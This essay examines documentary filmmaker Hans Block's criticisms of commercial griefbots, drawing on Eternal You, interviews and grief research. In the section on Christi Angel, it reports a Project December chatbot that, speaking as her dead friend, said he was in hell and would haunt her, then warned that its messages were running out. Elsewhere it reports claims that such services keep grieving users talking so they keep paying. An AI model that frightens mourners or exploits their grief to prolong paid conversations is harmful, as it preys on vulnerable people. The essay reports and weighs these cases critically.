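# Hans Block on commercial grief tech: his concerns and his calls for regulation

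## Who is Hans Block, and what did he find while making Eternal You?

Hans Block (born in Berlin in 1985) is a German documentary filmmaker, theatre director, author and musician. With Moritz Riesewieck he directed *Eternal You*, a 2024 documentary about companies that sell AI simulations of dead people and the mourners who use them. A griefbot is a chatbot, voice or avatar that imitates a particular dead person; some writers call it a "deadbot" or "thanabot". Grief tech is the wider class of commercial digital products for people in mourning, and the digital afterlife industry includes every company that makes money from the data, likeness or simulated presence of the dead. Block thinks this industry needs rules. He gave most of his interviews about the industry jointly with Riesewieck, and their views sometimes differ.

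Block and Riesewieck both studied directing at the Ernst Busch Academy of Dramatic Arts in Berlin, Riesewieck after studying economics. They and the artist Cosima Terrasse form the group Laokoon. *Block, Hans (Laokoon)*, a profile on the website of the physics laboratory CERN, describes the group as combining investigative and scientific research with films, essays, theatre and radio plays. Their first documentary, *The Cleaners*, showed the workers in Manila who decide which posts social media companies delete. It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in 2018 and won the Prix Europa for the best European television documentary of that year. Block said in Sloan Science & Film's *Reanimating the Dead* (2024) that the film helped some viewers understand for the first time what using social media leads to, and that he wanted to do the same for artificial intelligence, which is just as hard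 to film.

Before the second film, Goldmann published a book, *Die digitale Seele* ("The Digital Soul"), in September 2020 and reissued it in 2022 as *Vom Ende der Endlichkeit*. The film, *Eternal You*, premiered in Sundance's World Cinema Documentary Competition on 20 January 2024 (Ornelas, 2024, *"Eternal You" Begs the Question on AI*).

### The waiting list

The film began in 2018 with a website that offered virtual immortality. The directors thought it was a scam, but they signed up out of curiosity and were told they were on a waiting list. In *Hans Block, Moritz Riesewieck • Directors of Eternal You* (2024), Block told Cineuropa that a fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) planned to compile people's social media data and WhatsApp conversations into an avatar that would outlive them. Thousands were waiting, but there was no finished product. Block said the man "played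 with the hopes, the desires and the longings of thousands of people".

*The End of Mortality* (Riesewieck and Block, 2022), an English excerpt from the book's reissue, tells the same story in more detail and with much more sympathy. It names the company as Eternime and its founder as Marius Ursache, a Romanian with a medical degree who had joined an entrepreneurship programme at MIT and pitched the strangest idea he could think of. By his account, 40,000 people registered within days, some of them dying of cancer. (Riesewieck later gave the figure as about 30,000 and told Sloan Science & Film that he and Block could not check it.) People with weeks to live wrote to ask for access, and Ursache could not bring himself to answer them. The money ran out, his colleagues left, and he moved back in with his parents, but he kept the website up because he still believed in the idea. After his best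 friend died in a car accident, he returned to it with an app that gathered posts, calendar entries and fitness data from a small group of testers.

Riesewieck and Block came away from meeting Ursache "impressed", and they declined to say whether his technology would turn out to be the hero or the villain. He comes across quite differently in the 2024 interviews. The book is the fuller record, and it supports a charge of recklessness much better than one of fraud. Ursache was advertising to people who had no time to wait, and he had no idea how to build what he advertised.

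The directors first meant to film people who wanted to live for ever themselves. They had billionaires such as Peter Thiel and Elon Musk in mind, and the working title was "Eternal Me". But most of the customers they met wanted a simulation of somebody they had lost, so the title changed to "Eternal You", according to Block and Riesewieck's press kit for *Eternal You* (2024). They then had to wait for the technology, because for years the start-ups had little to show beyond announcements. Block told Business Doc Europe, in *Sundance World Cinema Doc Comp*, that they shot a great deal in 2023 "because of ChatGPT", and that he was proud they had not finished two years earlier.

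The finished film covers several services. Jason Rohrer, a game designer, runs Project December, a text service that simulates a dead person from details the customer supplies. Joshua Barbeau spent months talking to its simulation of his dead girlfriend, Jessica. Christi Angel used it to contact a dead friend, Cameroun, and the conversation frightened her. Justin Harrison's company You, Only Virtual (YOV) builds chat and voice simulations that it calls "versonas", including one of Harrison's mother. Stephenie Oney commissioned a voicebot of her late father so that her great-grandchildren could talk to him. In South Korea, the broadcaster MBC and the company Vive Studios staged a virtual-reality meeting between Jang Ji-sung and a figure of her daughter, who had died at seven. The film also includes BabyX, from the New Zealand company Soul Machines, a simulated infant that Mark Sagar modelled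 on his own living child rather than on a dead person. Three critics comment in the film: the MIT professor Sherry Turkle, the technology writer Sara M. Watson and Carl Öhman, who studies the afterlife industry.

Block and Riesewieck had rare access and were often in the room when founders tried early versions on their first clients. But the founders who took part were a small, self-selected group. Riesewieck told Amber Wilkinson, in *Ghosts in the machine*, that several companies never replied, nor did a former Google employee with a similar service, whereas Rohrer enjoys defending his views in public. Block sometimes generalises further than this sample allows. He told Wilkinson that the founders were "all white men" and wondered whether men build these things because they cannot give birth, though he added that he did not know. But the film's cast includes Hyunsuk Lee of Vive Studios and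 the MBC producer Kim Jong-woo, both Korean.

### How a griefbot works

Most text griefbots use a large language model, an AI system that learns from a very large body of text how to produce likely continuations. During training, the system adjusts its internal numbers until it assigns a high probability to the words that actually come next in a passage. At this stage, it usually contains nothing about the person a customer will later want to simulate.

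The customer then supplies a name, a few memories, turns of phrase, and perhaps old messages. A service can put these in a description at the start of the conversation, which the model processes before every reply. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the dead person's writing. When the customer types a message, the program adds it to the description and the conversation so far. The model calculates which words are likely to come next, the program picks one, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The program adds that reply to the text too, so it influences later replies.

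Suppose a woman enters that her father was a carpenter, hated hospitals and called her "kid". She then asks whether he forgives her for missing his last days. Nothing she entered answers that question, but the model still produces a reply because all it does is continue text. It can call her "kid" because she entered the nickname, but it bases the forgiveness on how parents in its training data talk to children who apologise. If she asks again, she may get a different answer, because the program usually chooses among the likely words partly at random. No step compares the reply with what her father thought. The training data also include ghost stories and cruelty, so a reply could be frightening or cruel instead of comforting.

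Older chatbots lacked this property. The glossary in the press kit contrasts newer chatbots with Eliza, the digital psychotherapist that Joseph Weizenbaum programmed between 1964 and 1966. Developers of programs like Eliza had to anticipate the questions and write the answers by hand.

The two directors lean toward different answers on how much of the dead person comes through in the replies. Riesewieck told Wilkinson that the personal data make a real difference, and that it is "not just pure coincidence" when a reply fits. Block remembered sitting behind users and finding nothing in the words on the screen, while the users felt deeply connected to them. Even the system's failures seemed alive to users, he said, because people try to see a human in an object. Both accounts could be true of the same conversation, since a few correct details may be enough for recognition, and the mourner supplies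 the rest. In the film, Watson objects that the details are thin to begin with, "digital breadcrumbs" of where someone has been and what they clicked on.

Voice services can start from more reliable material. HereAfter AI records a customer's life story while the customer is alive, through conversations with a chatbot or a human biographer. It then combines the story with other data into a replica for the family, as Practical Ethics' *On Grief and Griefbots* (2023) describes. A system that only played back such recordings could never make people say things they hadn't said. With voice cloning, the press kit explains, a neural network can copy a voice closely enough to deceive from a few minutes of speech, and the copy can then say whatever the maker or the customer wants. A voicebot links three programs: one turns the mourner's speech into text, a second generates a written answer, and a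 third speaks that answer in the cloned voice. The Oney family's bot combines answers the father recorded in life with others that software generated after his death.

Vive Studios spent eight months making the virtual-reality figure of Jang's daughter. According to Riesewieck and Block, the studio extracted the girl's voice from home videos and recordings, rebuilt her face and body, and animated them with the movements of a living child. The director searched terabytes of phone footage for traces of her personality. The figure's sentences came from other children, whose voices the studio mixed with the girl's. Jang met the figure in a green-screen studio, wearing a headset and gloves that tracked her movements. As the book describes it, the encounter was more like a dubbed film than a chatbot, but here too Jang heard her daughter's voice say things the girl had never said.

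### "Transcendental homelessness"

The directors say they could not imagine at first why anyone would want this. Block's explanation to Wilkinson was that fewer and fewer people in the West believe in an afterlife with God. He said this leaves a "transcendental homelessness" in dealing with death and grief, and the technology industry moves into the void with a new story. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács coined the phrase in *The Theory of the Novel* for a modern condition in which people no longer feel at home in a world with a given meaning. Riesewieck told Cineuropa that people still need a story of salvation, and that AI suits that role because it is bigger than us and we do not quite understand it.

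The evidence for the first step is weaker than the interviews suggest. The book cites a 2017 Pew Research Center survey of 24,500 adults in fifteen western European countries, along with work by the French sociologist Pierre Bréchon on the decline of organised religion. But its own footnote reports that a majority agreed that death is the end only in Belgium, Denmark and Sweden. In the United Kingdom, 36 per cent did. So churches have lost members, but a good part of the public has kept some hope of an afterlife, and the book acknowledges that only a few people believe nothing follows death. The press kit later claims that hundreds of millions can no longer believe in a life with God after death, which goes well beyond this evidence. The survey also covers only western Europe, while most of the film's users live in North America or South Korea.

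Angel doesn't fit this diagnosis well, because she believes in an afterlife. Beetz Brothers, the production company, says in its synopsis of *Eternal You* that she wants confirmation that her friend is doing well in heaven. Block also grants that talking to the dead is "a very old cultural thing", and Victorian spiritualism, which Wilkinson raised with him, flourished in a far more religious society than today's. Loss of faith can therefore hardly be the whole cause of the wish to talk to the dead.

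A narrower version of the argument holds up better. Religions gave mourners rituals and company as well as doctrine, and a person can keep the belief but lose the other two. Riesewieck and Block write that this lack became acute during the Covid pandemic, when hospital rules kept many people from their dying relatives. Riesewieck also points to loneliness and to questions people never had the chance to ask. This explanation doesn't depend on a collapse of belief in heaven, and it fits the people in the film better. The founders share it. Ursache told the directors that "we don't know how we're supposed to deal with death", and Block said nearly the same to Cineuropa. Since Block and the founders agree about the need, his complaint has to rest on how companies meet it.

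### How Block's view changed

Block has said that he became less critical of grief tech while making the film. He told Cineuropa that he and Riesewieck started out "very critical" and saw it as one more way for an industry to exploit people. "Of course, there is something in that," he said, but the users they met had "a serious longing" for something the culture no longer offers, and he could imagine being in their position one day. He told Sloan Science & Film that neither director could have pictured using such a service at the start, but that he was now "a bit more open to it, to be honest". Riesewieck similarly has no objection to trying a simulated conversation, but thinks the danger is that each exchange provokes the wish for another. Jang surprised them both by saying that her virtual meeting had helped her.

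In the press kit, the directors say the film is neither a blanket warning about AI nor an enthusiastic celebration of it, and that they want to unsettle viewers who feel sure of their position. They also describe the services as an experiment on the open heart, with mourners as the subjects. That language is hardly neutral, but both statements are probably sincere. Block's sympathy for the users grew, but he had less for the people selling to them. In the Cineuropa answer where he spoke of longing, he also said that these services need "the right framework" and do not take proper responsibility for the consequences of their use.

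## What does Block say companies owe the people they sell to?

Block gave his fullest answer to Wilkinson, though not as a formal argument. In his account, people come to these services in distress, often because a sudden death left no chance of a last conversation. The makers know that a simulation can draw such people in, and they sell it anyway. He therefore holds a maker responsible "if it deceives people" or pulls them into a conversation they can no longer control.

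Block was criticizing a view he summed up as "we are just the engineers", meaning that the company supplies a tool and what users do with it is up to them. He said this was "somehow a fair point, maybe" for somebody with that ideology, then called it "deeply cynical". The phrase is Block's paraphrase, but Rohrer says something similar in the film. Engadget's *Sundance documentary Eternal You shows how AI companies are ‘resurrecting’ the dead* quotes Rohrer as believing that "consenting adults can use that technology however they want" and are responsible for the results. Rohrer adds that it isn't his job to hold a technology back for fear of what somebody might do with it.

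By Block's argument, someone who gave the same simulation to the same mourners for free would be just as responsible as a company that sold it. The directors make a separate complaint about money. Block told Cineuropa that the start-ups had "one huge market" as their goal, and Riesewieck, in the Berlin interview *Eternal You*, called that market "lucrative" and said AI should not "capitalise on people's weaknesses". The worry is about incentives, since a company that charges by the message or the month gains from a mourner who can't stop.

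### Christi Angel's two conversations

Cameroun was Angel's first love and remained a close friend. She was too busy to answer his last text message, and he then fell into a coma and died of cirrhosis in late 2020. According to The Daily Beast's *It’s a Terrible Idea to Use AI to Resurrect the Dead*, she read about Barbeau's simulated girlfriend and hoped to make amends and to feel that Cameroun was at peace. Christianity Today's *AI Necromancy Impersonates the Dead* (2026), the fullest account of her case, says that as a Christian she ruled out a real séance but thought an artificial one might be all right. She filled in Project December's form and paid $9.99. Christianity Today dates this to early 2023, but Beaty's *Meet the women reincarnating their loved ones for one last conversation* (2024) dates it to 2021.

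The likeness startled her. The chatbot shortened words as Cameroun had, knew about his job in Chattanooga and brought up music they had both loved. It wrote that it was scared because it was not used to being dead, and that it was somewhere "dark and lonely". She asked whom it had met there, and it answered that they were mostly addicts. When she asked whether this was in heaven, it wrote, "Nope, in hell." It also said it was haunting a treatment centre where Cameroun had been a counsellor, and that it would haunt her. Before she could finish, the chatbot said it had only three messages left. She would have to buy more credit to go on talking.

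Angel backed away from the computer. She prayed for forgiveness, stopped using the service and found hardly anyone she could tell. Her mother, a Baptist preacher, avoided the subject. About a year later she went back, because she "needed to know he made it over to the other side". She reminded the chatbot of what it had written and asked whether it was still in hell. It replied that it was in a better place now, and she felt relieved. She has since told Christianity Today that she does not want to take the chatbot through life with her.

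Neither answer contained any information about Cameroun. In Christianity Today's account, the conversation had already mentioned a frightened dead man, a dark place and a crowd of addicts, so "hell" was a likely continuation. (Engadget, describing the film, puts the dark place and the addicts after hell, which would make the reply more abrupt.) A later question about whether he was *still* there made "not anymore" just as likely. The second answer was comforting, but it had no better basis than the first, which had frightened Angel for about a year.

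Block draws a stronger conclusion from cases like hers. He told Beaty that these systems are often designed to keep a conversation going by any means, and may ask a provoking question just as a user's credits run out. Angel's experience is weak evidence for this. The "hell" reply drove her away, though it was also her reason for coming back, and a company focused on revenue would do better with the tactic The Daily Beast imagines, feeding customers happy fictions. From what is known, the reply looks much more like carelessness than a sales technique.

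### Rohrer's reply

Just after the premiere, Riesewieck told Wilkinson that Rohrer had declined the directors' offer to see the film beforehand, but came to the premiere and happily argued with the audience. Block told Cineuropa that he thinks it is wrong to decline all responsibility, but that the film had to show someone who does, because Rohrer is not the only one and some of the others are very powerful.

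The directors are open about having shaped their portrait of Rohrer. In The Moveable Fest's *Hans Block and Moritz Riesewieck on a Conversation with the Unknown* (2024), Riesewieck said they were proud of how the film connects Rohrer's views with his users' experiences. He also called Rohrer's hobby of flying drones "such a good characterization of him". In the film, a drone nearly hits Rohrer's co-founder in the face right after Rohrer's speech about personal responsibility. Although the editing is pointed, Rohrer is expressing his own opinions in the speech.

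Angel's case is a good test of his appeal to consent. She was an adult who sought out the service and knew it was software. Turning her away would have meant deciding that she was too bereaved to choose for herself. Christianity Today reports that Project December also warns users that it may help or hurt and that they use it at their own risk.

That warning also supports Block's case, because it shows that the company expects some users to come to harm. But it is so general that few people who read "may hurt" would expect a simulated dead friend to claim to be in hell. The BFI's review of *Eternal You* quotes Rohrer as saying that the AI "essentially has a mind of its own", which weakens his defence. The replies are hard to predict, although a program doesn't need a mind for that, and customers can't know what they are consenting to if even the maker can't predict what the program will say.

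The maker also has some control over tone. Block told Wilkinson that the man behind the bot, apparently Rohrer, says he likes its spooky aspects and has it "fine-tuned that way". Other companies have tuned theirs in the opposite direction. In *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?*, Nieto McAvoy (2025) describes tests that she and her colleagues ran on several services. One simulated dead person called its own death "a bit foggy" and suggested a more cheerful subject, with emojis. The reply was clumsy and rather absurd, but a bot tuned this way would not have told Angel that her friend was in hell.

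### How far the self-driving car comparison goes

Block took his main comparison from Öhman, who says in the film that nobody can supply a self-driving car without making sure it doesn't kill people. Part of the comparison fits well, because a passenger and a mourner both hand control to a system they can't inspect. A passenger's choice to get in would not excuse a carmaker who knew about a fault. The maker can also learn how the product behaves more easily than any single customer can.

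But everyone agrees that a car crash is a failure, while people disagree about whether a painful reply is one. Some mourners want a hard conversation, and a simulated father who never said anything unwelcome might be a poor likeness. The same words can also affect people differently. In Paste's *Thanks to Evil AI, the Dead Don’t Die in Eternal You* (2024), the reviewer found the abruptness of "I'm in hell" hilarious until he saw how it affected Angel. Grief hurts without a chatbot, so it is hard to say how much pain the product added. A car can also kill pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, whereas a griefbot's user has chosen to use it, so Rohrer's appeal to consent is stronger than a carmaker's would be. The dead person usually hasn't consented, but that is a different objection.

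Medicine is a closer comparison than Öhman's car. Drugs affect patients differently, their side effects can be hard to tell from the illness, and patients agree to take them. People still expect the manufacturer to find out what a drug does, give specific warnings and act on reports of harm. This comparison supports a more modest conclusion for Block than the car does. A company need not guarantee that no mourner will be upset, but it does have to look for bad reactions and fix those it can foresee. It can surely foresee that a simulated dead person might claim to be in hell, because many users will ask where the dead person is.

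### Paying to keep somebody "alive"

Öhman also makes the strongest version of the complaint about money when he argues in the film that these avatars become the perfect salespeople for themselves, as Paste reports. A parent who has bought a replica of a dead child is unlikely to ignore it when it says it will disappear for ever without another payment. Block told Beaty something similar about existing users: "People feel like it's their duty to keep the conversation going."

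The pleading child is hypothetical, and no company in the film is known to have built one. The nearest real case is the simulated Cameroun counting down his last three messages. Project December limited the number of exchanges with its simulations from early on, and Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica*, about the newspaper story that made Barbeau known, describes the limit as the point at which "the bot dies". A spending cap on a video game would work in much the same way, but here the dead person seems to be running out of time.

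Even without a script, however, a monthly subscription can put pressure on customers, because they keep paying until they cancel, and cancelling can feel like letting the person die again. Harrison's account of his own habits illustrates this, although he offers it as reassurance. According to The Common Reader's *My Mother the Griefbot*, he talks to the simulation of his mother only a few times a month, finds it comforting just to know that he can, and supposes that most users ease off as he did. If this founder's guess about his customers is right, it counts against Block's fear of endless conversation but doesn't answer Öhman. A subscriber who logs in three times a month pays the same fee as one who logs in every night, and costs less to serve. If the comfort comes from knowing that the simulation is there, cancelling would take that comfort away.

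Harrison's main defence is that YOV meets a timeless need, and he seems sincere. When YOV (2021) announced its subscription service, Vault, his mother had stage 4 cancer and the first versona was based on his relationship with her. Block told Wilkinson that most of the founders had a close personal connection to a loss. But Block already accepts that the need is real. His argument starts there, because the urgency of the need makes customers vulnerable. Undertakers also meet a timeless need, and people still argue about how they charge. Harrison also promises more than most. In the film he says "Fuck death", and he calls mortality "a current reality" that he believes people can change, as The Daily Beast reports. A customer who takes that literally will find it harder to decide to stop paying.

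The complaint about money seems weak when applied to Rohrer. Project December sells conversations for $10 through a website that Beaty found clunky and unpolished. Ten thousand customers in a year would bring in $100,000 before costs, a small sum for a technology company, though only the company's accounts could show how much of its income is profit. But a small income doesn't affect whether Rohrer should have foreseen the "hell" reply. If anything, a small service is less able than a large company to look after a frightened customer, and Block's argument makes no exception for small companies.

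### How the companies charge in 2026

Lemire (2025), in *Eternal You Documentary Film Review*, faults the film for leaving out what the services cost, which she calls "a glaring omission". The criticism is fair, since the film is so concerned with exploitation and how a company charges affects how much it gains from a customer who can't let go.

Project December still cost $10 in the spring of 2026, according to Christianity Today. Fortune (2024) reported that Seance AI, which stages fictional séances, was free, with extras such as a synthetic voice for $10. According to The Hustle's *Will AI help us grieve better?*, the company said before its launch that it preferred to charge by the session because a monthly subscription might encourage people to contact the dead too often. So at least one founder had seen the problem that worries Block and had considered using prices to limit it.

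That model is unusual. Klawans, in *AI griefbots create a computerized afterlife*, relays the observation that most griefbot companies charge by subscription or by the minute, unlike funeral homes. Nieto McAvoy found subscriptions, free basic tiers with paid upgrades, and partnerships with insurers and care providers. She also writes that the platforms harvest emotional and biometric data to keep users engaged, which would give even a company offering a free service a reason to prolong the conversation.

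A higher price doesn't necessarily mean more pressure on the customer. Kim (2026), in *AI “grief videos” turn mourning into a $390 service in South Korea*, reports on a business that makes video clips of dead relatives speaking. The $390 price is 39 times that of Project December, but a finished clip can't ask the customer a question or say that its time is running out.

Estimates of the market's size are little help in judging profits. Beaty put the digital afterlife industry at more than £100 billion in 2024. The University of Georgia's *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* cites a forecast that the "digital legacy market" will reach $78.98 billion by 2034, which is less than Beaty's figure for ten years earlier. The two figures must cover different things, and neither shows what griefbots earn. Harrison claimed in 2024 that YOV had a waiting list of more than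 10,000 people, but that measures interest rather than sales.

Many mourners now bypass the specialist companies. Scientific American reports that some have recreated their dead on companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, or by prompting ChatGPT or Gemini. One man, Anthony, spent $30 on Botify, another companion platform, to build a version of his cousin a month after the cousin died. Almost two years later, he was still asking it for dating advice. Block's argument applies less directly to these companies. Rohrer and Harrison advertise to the bereaved, so they can hardly claim they didn't know mourners would use their products. A general chatbot company might claim that, at least until its users' conversations or complaints show otherwise.

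## Does Block's warning about harm to mourners hold up?

Block's argument about responsibility depends on the premise that talking to a griefbot can hurt the user. He supports this with three psychological claims. He told Wilkinson that weak replies seem alive to users because "we fill it with life". He told the Guardian in June 2024 that users soon forget they are talking to a machine. At Sundance, he told Ornelas that people are "pulled into it", that they may be unable to stop the conversation, and that it "can become kind of addictive".

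A mourner can find meaning in a clumsy sentence without forgetting that a program wrote it. She can also know this and still be unable to stop using the program. Only the claim about addiction describes a harm in itself, and it is also the hardest to study.

### Reading life into weak replies

This claim has the best support. Nieto McAvoy and her colleagues tried out griefbots, sometimes by simulating themselves, and found the replies flat. The more personal detail they supplied, the more artificial the replies felt, because the bots repeated the researchers' own phrases back to them.

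Mourners are more forgiving of a griefbot's mistakes. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used a griefbot for one month to two years. One man attributed his simulated uncle's memory lapses to the uncle's age. A woman whose simulated father sounded wrong told it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." She had noticed the mistake and was trying to correct it, which is more deliberate than the process Block describes.

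Mourners will overlook only some mistakes in a bot's imitation of the dead. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 bereaved adults hold two text conversations of about 20 minutes each, one with a bot that spoke as the dead person and one with a bot that spoke about them. A researcher generated the replies with GPT-4 from a short description the participant had supplied, and checked them before sending. Participants cared more about tone than about facts. One woman didn't mind Spanish endearments that her grandmother would never have used. But a man whose simulated stepfather called him "champ" nearly ended the session, according to CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost*. He told the researchers that once it sounded wrong, he "just couldn't get back into it".

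Block is right that mourners supply much of what makes these conversations feel alive. That doesn't make the conversations harmful, since people also talk to photographs and graves.

### Do users forget that it is a machine?

Taken literally, this claim fits the evidence badly. Anna Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners for the best-known early study, published in 2023. In Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025), Xygkou says the bots helped partly because none of the ten was confused about what they were talking to.

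The newer interviews gave similar results. One of Li and Lan's participants felt guilty for having thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She called the simulated grandmother and felt forgiven. "I know it is not real," she said, but it made her feel better. Errors also interrupted users' absorption and reminded them that they were using software.

Manning and colleagues saw something closer to what Block describes. Several participants began calling the third-person bot "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it introduced itself as speaking *about* the dead person. One explained, "I don't see this chatbot as a person, but I still say 'you.'" But this was a weak test of forgetting, because the researchers had explained the simulation and introduced the operator beforehand, and each reply took more than a minute to arrive.

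Block gave a better description in Roka (2024), *Presence after death*, where he wondered why humans humanise machines "against better judgment", which implies that they still know better. Riesewieck went further, telling Wilkinson that even clear-headed people who work in technology forget after a while that nobody is there. If he means moments of absorption, like those of a reader caught up in a novel, he is probably right. The interviews give no sign of a lasting false belief, although people who had held one might not recognise it or admit to it.

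### What happened to Jang Ji-sung's dreams

Jang's last conversation with her daughter was a quarrel in hospital, in which she told the girl not to push the other beds away. The virtual-reality meeting gave her a different last conversation. She had it once, found it helpful and did not want to repeat it. Riesewieck told Wilkinson that people around the world had thought nobody should run such an experiment on a grieving mother.

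But he also said that the virtual reality had "overwritten" Jang's dreams about her daughter, and he saw a subtle danger in that. Roka reports that Jang no longer has nightmares about the child. These may be two descriptions of the same change. If so, Jang's view of whether it was a loss or a gain should count for more than the directors', because the dreams were hers.

Riesewieck's worry about real and simulated experience becoming mixed has some support in Li and Lan's study. One woman showed an old photograph to her simulated grandmother, and the bot replied with a story about a windy day when the woman, as a girl, had refused to wear a scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. She could not remember this and began to wonder whether she had forgotten it or the program had invented it. Another woman said that she was gradually forgetting her father's sternness, because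 she did not want him to become like that, even though she knew she was using a program.

No one knows how often this happens. Li and Lan had no comparison group of mourners without griefbots, who also idealise the dead. Still, false memories seem a more realistic danger for adults than forgetting that the bot is a machine, and Block has emphasised them much less.

### "Kind of addictive"

Clinicians generally speak of addiction when someone keeps doing something despite the harm it causes and tries but fails to stop. Block's wording is looser and more hedged. Riesewieck told Roka that an unanswered question works like a cliffhanger in a television series, so the user keeps chatting and may give up real social contacts. Christi Angel's return to the bot that had frightened her fits this explanation, but she stayed away for about a year first.

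Joshua Barbeau, the heaviest user in the film, routinely told the simulated Jessica about his day. He objects to being treated as ill. Frequent use alone would not show that he is, and a viewer who thinks it does may be assuming that there is one proper way to grieve. *Never say goodbye*, an analysis of documentaries and the websites of six services, finds such assumptions in the debate about whether griefbots help or hinder "healthy" grieving.

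Riesewieck made a similar point to Ornelas. In some cultures talking to the dead is a tradition, he said, and Western critics should not call it unnatural just because their own societies are unused to it. That is a good reason for Block to be more careful with the word "addictive", since few people would call a woman an addict for speaking to her ancestors every morning. But a griefbot invents replies, and the company that runs it can cut off a user's access. As *Beloved Afterlives* (2026) argues, a commercial provider decides what the representation can say and who can end the interaction. A tradition of talking to the dead therefore doesn't show whether a griefbot subscription is safe.

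Many of the people researchers have interviewed share Block's fear. CU Boulder reports that all 16 of Manning's participants said they would use the technology again, but almost all worried about what it would do to grieving relatives. One woman thought her brother "could get addicted to trying to figure it out", because no answer about the death would ever be enough for him. These were predictions, mostly about other people, made after less than an hour of use. In *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report similar worries among 25 members of the public in Guangdong, who were not chosen for experience with griefbots. So people seem to fear dependence whether or not they have used the technology.

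Li and Lan's interviews are more useful here, because nine of their 26 participants had used a griefbot for a year or more. One called the bot a crutch that could support her for a moment. Another kept his distance from a simulated friend because he didn't want to get hurt again. Most knew about the risk of relying on it too much, and some limited their use. But the researchers recruited on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning, so people who had given up in distress or withdrawn from others altogether were unlikely to volunteer. Xygkou's team expected users to withdraw and were surprised to find them "more capable of conducting normal socializing". With ten participants, that is only a reason to doubt that withdrawal is inevitable.

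There is some evidence of dependence on ordinary chatbots. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) summarises work by Fang and colleagues, who found heavy use and bad outcomes both among people who already had a problem with companion chatbots and among people who attached easily and had little social life. This fits a warning from Robert Neimeyer, a grief therapist who worked with Xygkou. He told Scientific American that the 7 to 10 per cent of bereaved people who are persistently insecure in their relationships are the most vulnerable to "a kind of addictive engagement" with griefbots.

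Some researchers think prolonged grief, a disorder of intense and lasting yearning that disrupts daily life, involves the brain's reward system much as addiction does. Manevich and Haber (2026), in *Non-death loss and GenAI*, consider it plausible that a griefbot could activate the same mechanism, but they say nobody has yet shown this. Block's claim is likewise reasonable as a warning about some users, but no study of griefbots has measured compulsive use.

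### "The seance never has to end"

Sherry Turkle makes a related argument that doesn't depend on mourners becoming addicted. With a griefbot, she says, "the seance never has to end". Unlike a medium, the program is available every night, so a mourner may keep putting off accepting the death.

The psychologist Mary-Frances O'Connor told Scientific American that the brain encodes a loved one as permanent, and that grieving means slowly learning that the person has gone. A lifelike simulation could interfere with that learning, especially in the first shock of loss, when many people already feel that the dead are present. Nora Lindemann, a technology ethicist quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. 'Ghost' of a Deceased Loved One?*, fears that users will live in a "somewhat pretend, in-between stage".

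A long dispute in grief research complicates this argument. Many psychologists no longer think that mourners must detach from the dead. They use the term "continuing bonds" for memories, rituals and conversations with somebody who has died. Earlier research had not confirmed whether keeping such bonds helps more than giving them up when Hewson, Galbraith and colleagues reviewed the subject in *The impact of continuing bonds following bereavement* (2023). Turkle may be right about a bond with something that answers back, but she can't conclude from the general research that bonds with the dead are harmful.

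Manevich and Haber report a study by Kawashima and colleagues, who found that bereaved people who wanted a digital bond with the dead had more severe prolonged grief about five months later. The study measured the wish for such a bond rather than the effect of using a griefbot, so it doesn't directly support Block's warning. People in the worst grief may be the ones who most want such a bond. Eisma, de Lang and colleagues (2025) give some reason to think so in *Prolonged grief symptoms and lingering attachment predict approach behavior toward the deceased*. They surveyed 72 bereaved adults and recorded how much attention each paid to pictures of the person who had died. Those with more symptoms of prolonged grief were more drawn to the dead person.

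That still ought to worry the companies, because it suggests that their most eager customers may be among the most unwell. Lu and colleagues cite rates of prolonged grief disorder of about 9.8 per cent after natural deaths and 49 per cent after unnatural ones such as accidents, suicide and violence. Block says that many users come to griefbots after a sudden death. If he is right, the industry draws many of its customers from a group at high risk of the disorder, whether its products then help or harm them.

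### Comfort and recovery

A woman in Manning's study said during her session that she was getting "the closure I needed so bad". There is no reason to doubt that participants in this study and in Li and Lan's found comfort, but neither study used a grief scale before and after participants tried a griefbot. Evidence of recovery would have to show that their symptoms fell and stayed down, compared with those of similar mourners who had no griefbot.

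Manning's participants were also in a relatively safe position. Thirteen of the 16 had lost the person at least two years earlier, and ten had chosen a grandparent. A facilitator stayed with them throughout. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the technology would affect a woman who uses it alone two weeks after losing her spouse.

Other researchers have measured recovery with related methods. Adelaide University's *Breakthrough study reveals promising therapy for prolonged grief* (2026) describes a treatment called induced after-death communication, which uses guided eye movements or tapping. Symptoms of grief fell in 43 bereaved adults after two 90-minute sessions. *Living Memory Home for Dementia Care Pairs (LMH-4-DCP)* reports on a 100-person pilot study of the Living Memory Home, a website with writing exercises and imagined dialogue. Participants' scores on the PG-13,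 a standard questionnaire for prolonged grief, fell over one week. Neither study used an AI simulation of the dead person. The results make it plausible that a short, structured encounter could help, as Jang also reported, but they don't show that a bot would help a mourner who consults it for years.

In *Digital grief technology to support bereavement*, Soh, Goh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 articles and listed reductions in grief and depressive symptoms among the benefits. But their review also covers online therapy, support groups and memorials, so a company can't cite that result as evidence for griefbots. The average effect is uncertain even for digital treatments designed to relieve prolonged grief. *Global prevalence of prolonged grief disorder during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports an average improvement of 0.38 of a standard deviation, with a margin of error that includes no effect.

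The missing experiment would be difficult to run because researchers would have to give simulations of the dead to people in acute grief, some of whom might get worse. *The Sound of Grief* notes that such experiments are ethically delicate. Companies already provide these simulations to people in acute grief, without the follow-up an experiment would include. Block also told Roka that losing access to a service could be like "a second death". Researchers could study that by following customers after a company closes, without giving anybody a griefbot.

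### Children

Nearly all the evidence comes from adults. The youngest person in Li and Lan's study was 17, and she had spent a month talking to a simulated celebrity. Manning, who lost his sister when he was 11, told CU Boulder that he finds it "a very scary thought" that ChatGPT might have replied to him as his sister late at night. Manevich and Haber report that clinicians have had strong reservations about giving AI tools to children who are about to lose a parent. But one of Lu's participants thought a simulation could help a child who barely remembers a dead parent.

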